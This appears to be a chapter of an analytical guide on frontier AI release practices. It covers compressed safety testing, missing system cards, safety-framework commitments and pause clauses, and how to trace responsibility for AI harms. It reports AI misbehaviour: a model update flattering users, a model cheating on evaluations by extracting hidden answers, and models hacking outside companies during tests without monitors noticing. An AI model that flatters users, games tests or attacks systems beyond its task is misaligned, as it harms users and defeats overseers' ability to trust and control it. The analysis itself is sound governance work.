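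OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of the team that ran the checks said a week was enough to finish them, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

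The party is weak evidence of hurry, since OpenAI could have celebrated the launch of the earlier version. The fallback plan is a good innocent explanation for setting the date in advance, because the company could keep the date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan could work only if someone had time to notice a problem. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that the group would have limited time to study them.

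The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI compressed its safety work to meet the release date, which its own representative conceded was "not the best way to do it". It does not show that the model was dangerous, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. Readers could judge how meaningful the review was if they knew when the group received the results and when it gave its advice. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

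### From months to days

Eleven months later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days with o3, a newer and more capable model than GPT-4, which had undergone six months of testing. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The AI news site The Decoder summarised the report in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

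Most of the sources were anonymous, but METR, an outside organisation that tests what AI models can do, made a similar point publicly. It reported that it had relatively little time to examine o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

The published figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
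| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testing before release |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | OpenAI's checks for catastrophic risks |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Testing by staff and outside testers |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Four weeks | One outside tester's access before release |

METR's figure for GPT-5 shows that testing time did not simply keep falling. Comparing six months for one model with a few days for another also doesn't account for how many people worked on each, or how much the developer could reuse from earlier tests. The *Financial Times* report is good evidence that testers of o3 had little time and were worried about it, but weaker evidence of how much testing OpenAI dropped.

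OpenAI had committed to checking whether further training could make a model more useful for building, say, a biological weapon. These checks need special data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A reviewer can verify a claim like this by comparing the list of promised tests with the list of completed ones.

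Another complaint was that companies tested an earlier version of a model than the one they released. Developers often give testers a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training, and then keep working on the model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists tests on a "near-final" checkpoint and warns that the released model's exact results may vary. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Repeating a sample of the most important tests on the released model would take little work and would show whether the earlier results still hold.

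### Outside testers in 2026

By July 2026, some outside testers had only days with a model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these problems on testers' dependence on access that companies grant voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on a company's "good side".

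Evaluators sometimes can't reach an answer even with more time and better access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safety restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

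METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks.

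OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review led to no changes it considered problematic, but it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. So when a company announces that outsiders tested a model, a reviewer should ask what the testers concluded, what they could not measure and whether they were free to publish their findings.

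### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 without publishing a system card, and described it as its most capable model. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had completed its tests before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer report in late June. Critics accused it of breaking public promises to report on its models' capabilities and risks.

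Google's timetable for reporting on its model depended on what it counted as a release. It called the March version a "preview" and promised, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a detailed report once the whole series was generally available. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reports that sixty British lawmakers objected in an open letter. They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. A reviewer should do the same, since a preview can harm people just as a finished product can.

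Because of the delay, outsiders could not check Google's tests for three weeks. The tests may still have been done on time, since writing a public document takes time. But whoever approved the release must have relied on something, so a reviewer would learn more from whether they had a dated, written summary of the results than from the date of the card. If they had one, Google could have published an edited version within days. If they had none, the approval itself needs explaining.

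xAI's Grok 4 is a more serious case. Elon Musk's company launched it on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The launch presentation did not mention the episode, according to Axios (2025), in *xAI debuts Grok 4*. Grok 4 had no system card. An outside adviser to xAI said that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported.

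xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. That is the date of its last update, so xAI may have posted an earlier version. According to the card, Grok 4 on the web answered 71% of questions correctly on the written part of a test of practical virology, where human experts scored 22%. xAI also reports that it has added filters against help with biological weapons. It gives no date for the filters, and its results cover the versions available when it wrote the card.

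If the filters were working on 9 July, only xAI's documents were late. If xAI added the filters after that date, it released a model with expert-level biology skills without the protection it later considered necessary. The filters' deployment logs would show which happened.

A company may also omit a system card because its rules don't require one. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that other models outperformed it and that it was "not a frontier model". Even a less capable model can have new faults, however. The reviewer should check that the rule existed before the release and that the company applies it consistently.

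Corrections belong in the record too. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which covers a later xAI model, is dated 12 August 2026. Five days later, xAI corrected several test results, including those on self-harm, and listed the changes in the card. Such a list makes a review easier, but the reviewer should still save the first version, since the people who approved the release may have relied on the uncorrected figures.

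### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company released a model update that flattered users. The automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process included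 no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The fault came partly from combining changes that had each looked useful alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result, so it was likely to favour the tendency to agree with users that OpenAI should have been checking for.

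The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user data overrule the human testers, and OpenAI's account supports him. It is less clear whether the company also hurried, because OpenAI mentions no deadline or cut tests. It could have held the update for another week while testers worked out what felt wrong. A reviewer would need to know whether anyone suggested this and what reason they were given for not doing it.

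OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block future launches over problems of this kind, even when the figures looked good. The best evidence that it has kept its word would be a later release delayed because testers were uneasy.

### Use inside the company

A review that begins with the public launch can miss the most dangerous period. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during one of its own tests, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

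OpenAI had "intentionally" left its safeguards off for that test, and its monitoring failed to flag the attack, according to Gioino. Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during tests without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said models inside these companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing.

Testers have a good reason to turn some safeguards off, because they cannot find out what a model is able to do if it refuses to try. xAI also removed safeguards when it measured Grok 4's dangerous abilities. The need to test explains why the model was free to attempt an attack, but not why the attempt could reach another company or why nobody noticed. The reviewer should therefore treat a model's first internal use with access to tools or a network as a release, with its own date, tests and approval.

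### When exceptions become the standard

Some releases look normal only because the company has grown used to exceptions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets kept hot gas from leaking out. Putty in each joint was supposed to keep the gas from touching the seals at all, so any damage to a seal meant the joint had not worked as designed. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they studied it and concluded that the remaining safety margin was enough. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. They went on to accept more damage by the same reasoning and came to expect what had once been a warning, until a seal failed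 on an unusually cold morning.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. A reviewer who looks only for broken rules would therefore miss this kind of failure. Each decision can look reasonable next to the previous one, so the reviewer has to compare each one with the original standard.

Suppose a company tests four successive versions of a product for twelve, ten, eight and six weeks. Each cut is a quarter or less, but together they halve the testing time. The simplest way to spot this gradual reduction is to list every exception across all releases, grouped by the test it affected. Warning signs include a reason copied from the previous release, a "temporary" waiver with no end date, and approval by increasingly junior staff. Sometimes the company eventually rewrites the rule to match what it already does.

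A record of past exceptions that caused no harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each exception carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, a company that makes ten exceptions has about a 60% chance of seeing no serious accident.

OpenAI's testing times partly fit the pattern. In 2024, a company representative recalled that the team reacted to the compressed week of testing for GPT-4o by saying "Let's not do it again". A year later, testers of o3 had days. However, the two accounts cover different tests, and METR later had four weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI's internal list of exceptions could show whether the short period had become its standard.

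Exceptions can also be sensible. If engineers waive the same test five times because it keeps raising false alarms, they should replace it. This differs from normalisation only if someone who was free to reach the opposite conclusion has gathered fresh evidence that the test was wrong.

### Whether shorter testing can be better

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for faults that testers already know how to recognise. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. A person who checks 100 a day would need 300 days, while an automated system could finish in hours.

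Preparation can also shorten the final stage. OpenAI held rehearsals for GPT-4o, so testers could start as soon as they had the model. The checks therefore involved more work than was done in that single week.

Automated testing helps less with faults nobody has thought of. Even a very large number of test conversations would not have revealed the flattery problem unless the test could detect flattery. Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which summarises the *Financial Times* report. Other harms, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot, take time to develop. If a model cheats, someone has to examine its work and decide what counts, as METR did.

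A company can check whether its new, shorter tests work as well as the longer ones by running them on an older model whose faults it already knows. Suppose twelve weeks of testing once found 40 serious faults in a model, 28 of them in the first week. If the new tests find 38 of the 40 in five days, they have largely replaced the longer process. If they find only 28, they do no better than the first week of the old tests, and the company has mainly cut testing time. The company should also examine which faults the new tests missed, because two involving children's medicine doses could matter more than ten minor ones.

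That comparison can make the new tests look better than they are if their designers built them around the same 40 faults. The company should also count the serious faults that users report in the first few months after each release, adjusting for changes in how many people use the product and how they use it. If testing time falls and these reports do not rise, the company's defence is much stronger. The reviewer would need the dated log of findings, the saved older model, the list of dropped tests and the incident reports.

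## How to tell whether a safety promise will hold

A safety promise is meant to commit a company to a course of action before a rival's launch gives it a reason to hurry. Frontier developers usually make such promises in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which safeguards each capability requires before training or release can proceed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to GovAI researchers Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

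### Five questions

Suppose the vendor of the clinic assistant promises never to release a version unsafe for children. Five questions help to judge how far to trust that promise.

1. Is the trigger observable? "Unsafe for children" could mean almost anything. If the vendor promises to hold back any version that gets more than one in 1,000 test doses wrong, anyone with the results can check.
2. Who decides whether the company has reached it? If the chief executive who wants the launch also interprets the results, doubtful cases will tend to go the same way.
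3. What does breaking the promise cost? In the earlier example, skipping the tests left the vendor $1 million better off. If it owed its clinics a $1.5 million refund for breaking its word, it would still gain by doing so unless the chance of discovery was above two in three.
4. Can the company rewrite the promise alone? The vendor can change a policy on its website the day before a release, but it would need the clinics' consent to change a contract.
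5. What happens if a rival does not follow? Some promises lapse when a competitor is less careful, which is when the temptation to break them is strongest.

### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of model capabilities with the security and safeguards they required. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to meet those requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

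Parts of the trigger were specific, such as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could begin to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the trigger at a sixth of the level that worried it, so a model just below the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be two-thirds of the way to that level. The trigger for misuse was vaguer, since it depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of a catastrophe.

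Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions because of others' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition would not justify loosening them. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

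The 2023 policy was weaker on the other questions. Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that could not veto changes.

A year later, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and a late test may be better than a rushed one. But the main consequence of the lapses was that Anthropic relaxed its requirements, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

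### The broader clause of the second version

The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. In the wording of the May 2025 revision, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

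The exception had once required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, but now a careless competitor was enough, or even a forecast that one was about to cross the line. Every developer can also argue that it adds only a little to the existing risk. If five developers each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can call its share small next to the other eight points, though together they add ten.

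The clause was in a footnote, while the main text still committed Anthropic to restrict training and release if it could not meet its requirements. Many people therefore took the pause commitment as binding. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get this impression. He adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The second version did include this warning, but the first made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

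On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the requirements of its third level of security, which it first put into effect that same month (Anthropic, 2026). The level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that run its models. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, rather than from theft by a few employees. This may be right, but a reviewer should look closely at any requirement that a company narrows shortly before having to meet it.

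### What binds Anthropic now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and on 2 December it still listed the latest revision, version 3.4 of 8 July, as current.

| Status in version 3.4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Binding whatever rivals do | Keep safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the existing ones; publish a Risk Report every three to six months; protect staff who report breaches; commission an outside check of procedures about once a year |
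| Conditional on rivals | Delay training or release if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards; try to match a competitor's better safeguard |
| Public goal | The targets in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety improvements |
| Recommendation to the industry | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control; protect the most capable models from theft even by well-resourced attackers |

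An appendix on competitors sets out the conditional duties, two of which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until it can match or exceed their overall level of safety. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match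 it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these duties requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. The pressure to cut safety is greatest in that situation, which is the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

The second condition is also hard to satisfy because it depends on every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Even if all five did, Anthropic would need strong evidence about safeguards that its rivals may keep secret.

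If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish that comparison and explain how it affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

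A goal is easy to mistake for a duty. Anthropic writes that it "will" keep and analyse records of all critical AI development once it reaches the highest threshold. But this statement is in the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic elsewhere describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic may change these goals, though it must maintain the Roadmap and report on its progress.

A goal can still be easier to check than a duty. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of programmes run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a point of comparison, although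 Anthropic judged its own result. Anthropic also aims to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Breaking a binding duty carries no fixed penalty. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board must hear of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. But until July, Anthropic had to show the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show it to only 200 employees, so fewer people can spot a misleading omission. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with these laws, so anyone who wants to know what a regulator could enforce needs to read that document too.

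### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

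This is the collective action problem again, and the race models support part of the argument, though they differ on how much rivals would slow down if one firm held back. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because it expected to face the problem, before it had tried pausing and seen how its rivals responded.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Some later requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".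 Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those requirements loosely, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Strict thresholds also tempted Anthropic not to declare that it had reached them, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic dropped the old threshold because it was vague or because a model was about to reach it. In its favour, Anthropic had already published a report on that model's sabotage risk, even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one.

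Under the new policy, Anthropic still has some reason to put off declaring a model highly capable, because once it does, it may have to delay or submit to outside review.

### What the critics fear

Williams and Freund set out the main objections to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the commitment was binding. Without it, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies release anyway will draw less. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and may use its decision as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

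Their verdict is mixed, though more positive than the rather negative view they held before studying the details. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it did weaken its commitment to add stronger ones in future. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only staff can use, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

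In their analysis, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, because a company that relies on an exception has a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small even when it isn't. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused alone, and Williams and Freund already thought such a pause unlikely. If there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have paused, dropping the promise gave up real protection.

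### A voluntary delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the decision proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. This is good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but little evidence of what the policy would force less willing leaders to do.

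The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but they may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint.

Amodei (2026) made a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pledge has no exception for competitors, but it applies only if the company's own beliefs change, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

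### OpenAI's clause and Google's condition

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

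These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's second version, which allowed a forecast to trigger the exception and set no minimum. But the minimum in OpenAI's clause depends on the competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a comparable system with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective. The only limit on that drop would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

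The 2025 clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing major training runs, but the company was still working on a framework to put that into practice. Anyone relying on the clause would need to check whether the newest text keeps both the permission and its conditions.

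Google DeepMind took a position like Anthropic's a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

The case for conditional promises is that companies are more likely to keep them and can use them to reward careful rivals. But if two developers each promise strong safeguards only if the other has them, they both keep their word whether both have strong safeguards or both have weak ones. The outcome depends on what each expects and can verify about the other. A conditional promise is therefore worth more if the company also publishes enough about its safeguards for rivals to check them.

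The table scores the frameworks from 0 (little protection) to 2 (strong protection).

| Question | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger observable? | 1: some numerical tests, run privately | 1: report dates are public, but rivals' safeguards are hard to see | 1: a rival's release is public, but its safeguards may not be | 1: defined capabilities, tested privately |
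| Who decides? | 0: the company | 1: the company, with the Trust's approval in some cases | 0: the company | 0: the company |
| What does a breach cost? | 1: reputation, with a clear promise to break | 1: reputation, with a yearly outside check | 0: mainly reputation | 0: mainly reputation |
| Can the company rewrite it alone? | 1: yes, after consulting the Trust | 1: yes, after consulting the Trust | 0: yes | 0: yes |
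| What if a rival does not follow? | 2: the promise holds except in an extreme emergency | 1: existing safeguards stay, but a close race brings no duty to delay | 1: safeguards may fall, but not to the rival's level | 0: Google may not adopt some safeguards |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one weak answer can undo the others. The 2023 policy scored highest on the question about rivals, but it lost that strength when Anthropic rewrote the clause a year later. A company can improve several of these answers without waiting for its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and require board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level.

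## How to trace who controlled a harm

When an AI system harms someone, it is easy to blame whoever acted last, because that action is the most visible. The decisions that made the harm likely may have been made months earlier, several companies up the supply chain. An investigator can find them in three steps.

1. List the decisions that led to the harm and who made each one.
2. For each decision, ask who could have changed it, who knew or should have known the risk, who gained, and who had the means to prevent or repair the harm.
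3. Compare the answers with who is getting the blame.

Blame usually depends on control and knowledge rather than gain, since people can profit from a decision innocently. Gain still points to possible motives and to who might fairly pay. Who has the means to repair the harm matters even when nobody is at fault, because an injured person still needs help. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that civil law often considers who benefited from an action and who was able to intervene.

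### Writing the list

Every line of the list should name a person or body that acted or failed to act. The US commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks reported that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) objects that such sentences don't show who failed or which job to redesign. The commission had deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson wants names mainly to help reformers, who need to know who decided what and which realistic alternatives they had, rather than to punish people.

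The investigator should describe the harm precisely. No individual caused all the damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but Thompson suggests it is easier to find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

The list should include omissions and default settings, which can matter as much as any active choice. It should also record what each person knew and when, because a risk looks more obvious after an accident than before.

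### A patient sent home

Suppose a hospital buys an AI triage tool, which sorts people arriving at the emergency department into those who need urgent care and those who can go home. A vendor built the tool on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. A nurse has 20 seconds to approve or reject each recommendation. A woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The tool recommends sending her home, and the nurse approves. The woman is having a heart attack, and the delay in treatment permanently damages her heart. The hospital suspends the nurse.

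The vendor had advertised the tool as 97% accurate, which was true, since it made 30 mistakes in tests on 1,000 patients. But 100 of those patients needed urgent care, and the tool would have sent eight of them home. The vendor left this 8% miss rate out of its sales material.

The hospital sees 200 patients a day. If a tenth of them need urgent care, the tool will recommend sending home one or two of those patients on an average day. Reading each patient's notes properly takes three minutes, which adds up to ten hours of nursing time a day. At 20 seconds each, the checks take just over an hour.

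| Decision | Who could have changed it | Who knew or should have known the risk | Who gained | Who could have prevented or repaired the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the general model for medical use | The developer's head of product | The developer knew it had not tested the model on triage | The developer, in fees | The developer, by requiring medical tests first |
| Advertise 97% accuracy and leave out the missed emergencies | The vendor's chief executive | The vendor knew the 8% figure | The vendor, in sales | The vendor, by disclosing the figure or sending doubtful cases to a doctor |
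| Buy the tool without a local trial | The hospital's purchasing director | The director should have asked how many emergencies the tool missed | The hospital, in time and money | The hospital, by running a trial |
| Allow 20 seconds per case | The hospital's operations director | The director should have known how long it takes to read the notes | The hospital, by nearly nine nursing hours a day | The hospital, by allowing more time |
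| Approve the recommendation | The nurse, with little real chance to do so | The nurse knew that symptoms vary, but not how often the tool was wrong | Nobody | The nurse, by calling a doctor if she had noticed the problem |
| Make no follow-up calls | The hospital's medical director | The director should have known that any triage method misses some emergencies | The hospital, in staff time | The hospital, by phoning patients a few hours later |

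The hospital has blamed the person who had the least time and information and gained nothing. The hospital itself made three of the other decisions. But the number of rows does not measure blame, because an investigator could split one decision into several. The vendor appears in only one row, but it alone knew the 8% figure.

Tracing control does not automatically clear the nurse either. If the summary on her screen had begun with "crushing chest pain", 20 seconds would have been enough for her to stop the discharge.

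If the vendor had stated on the first page of its offer that the tool missed eight in every 100 emergencies, much of the blame would move to the hospital. Its managers would have known to expect one or two dangerous recommendations a day and would still have given nurses 20 seconds to catch them. The vendor would have to defend selling a tool with that error rate, but the hospital could not say the vendor had misled it. Disclosure alone would not be enough if the vendor could also see from its logs that nurses were approving cases in seconds, because it could have warned the hospital or changed the design.

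For the nurse, disclosure changes nothing unless the hospital passes the figure on and gives her time to use it.

### Why many hands are a weak excuse

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, making it hard to hold any of them responsible. He rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" often suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible then stops. If only the organisation is responsible, an engineer who objected is as guilty or as innocent as every other member. Thompson would still fine organisations, but not as a substitute for identifying the individuals responsible.

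Thompson's test in *Restoring Responsibility* is that people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies this test to the excuses people in large organisations give.

One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. If that cleared one person, it would clear every possible replacement too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other action been enough to produce it. Suppose two hospital directors both approved the 20-second limit, though one signature was enough. Each can truthfully say that the limit would have gone ahead anyway, but both approvals still count as causes. A developer that defends a hurried release by citing its rivals is making a similar excuse, and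 it is still responsible for the harm its own product causes.

Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee the exact mistake doesn't excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson's example is that strong incentives to finish a job quickly raise the risk that safety suffers. The operations director could have predicted that rushed nurses would miss some emergencies, though not what would happen to this patient.

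People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. The operations director may have had no money for more nurses, but could have used the tool for fewer patients or told the board that the checks were too short. The director is responsible for choosing among the available options.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than their individual faults seem to explain. He would make specific people responsible for finding and correcting flaws in how the organisation works, so that somebody is accountable if a known flaw is left in place.

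### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding people accountable for harm from computer systems. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since updated them for machine learning.

The first barrier is the number of people involved, and ready-made models add more. The triage tool's errors could come from the developer's training data, the vendor's changes or the way the hospital writes its notes. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge".

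A second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable natural hazards. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. If accuracy later drops, they can call that a bug, even if their own negligence caused it.

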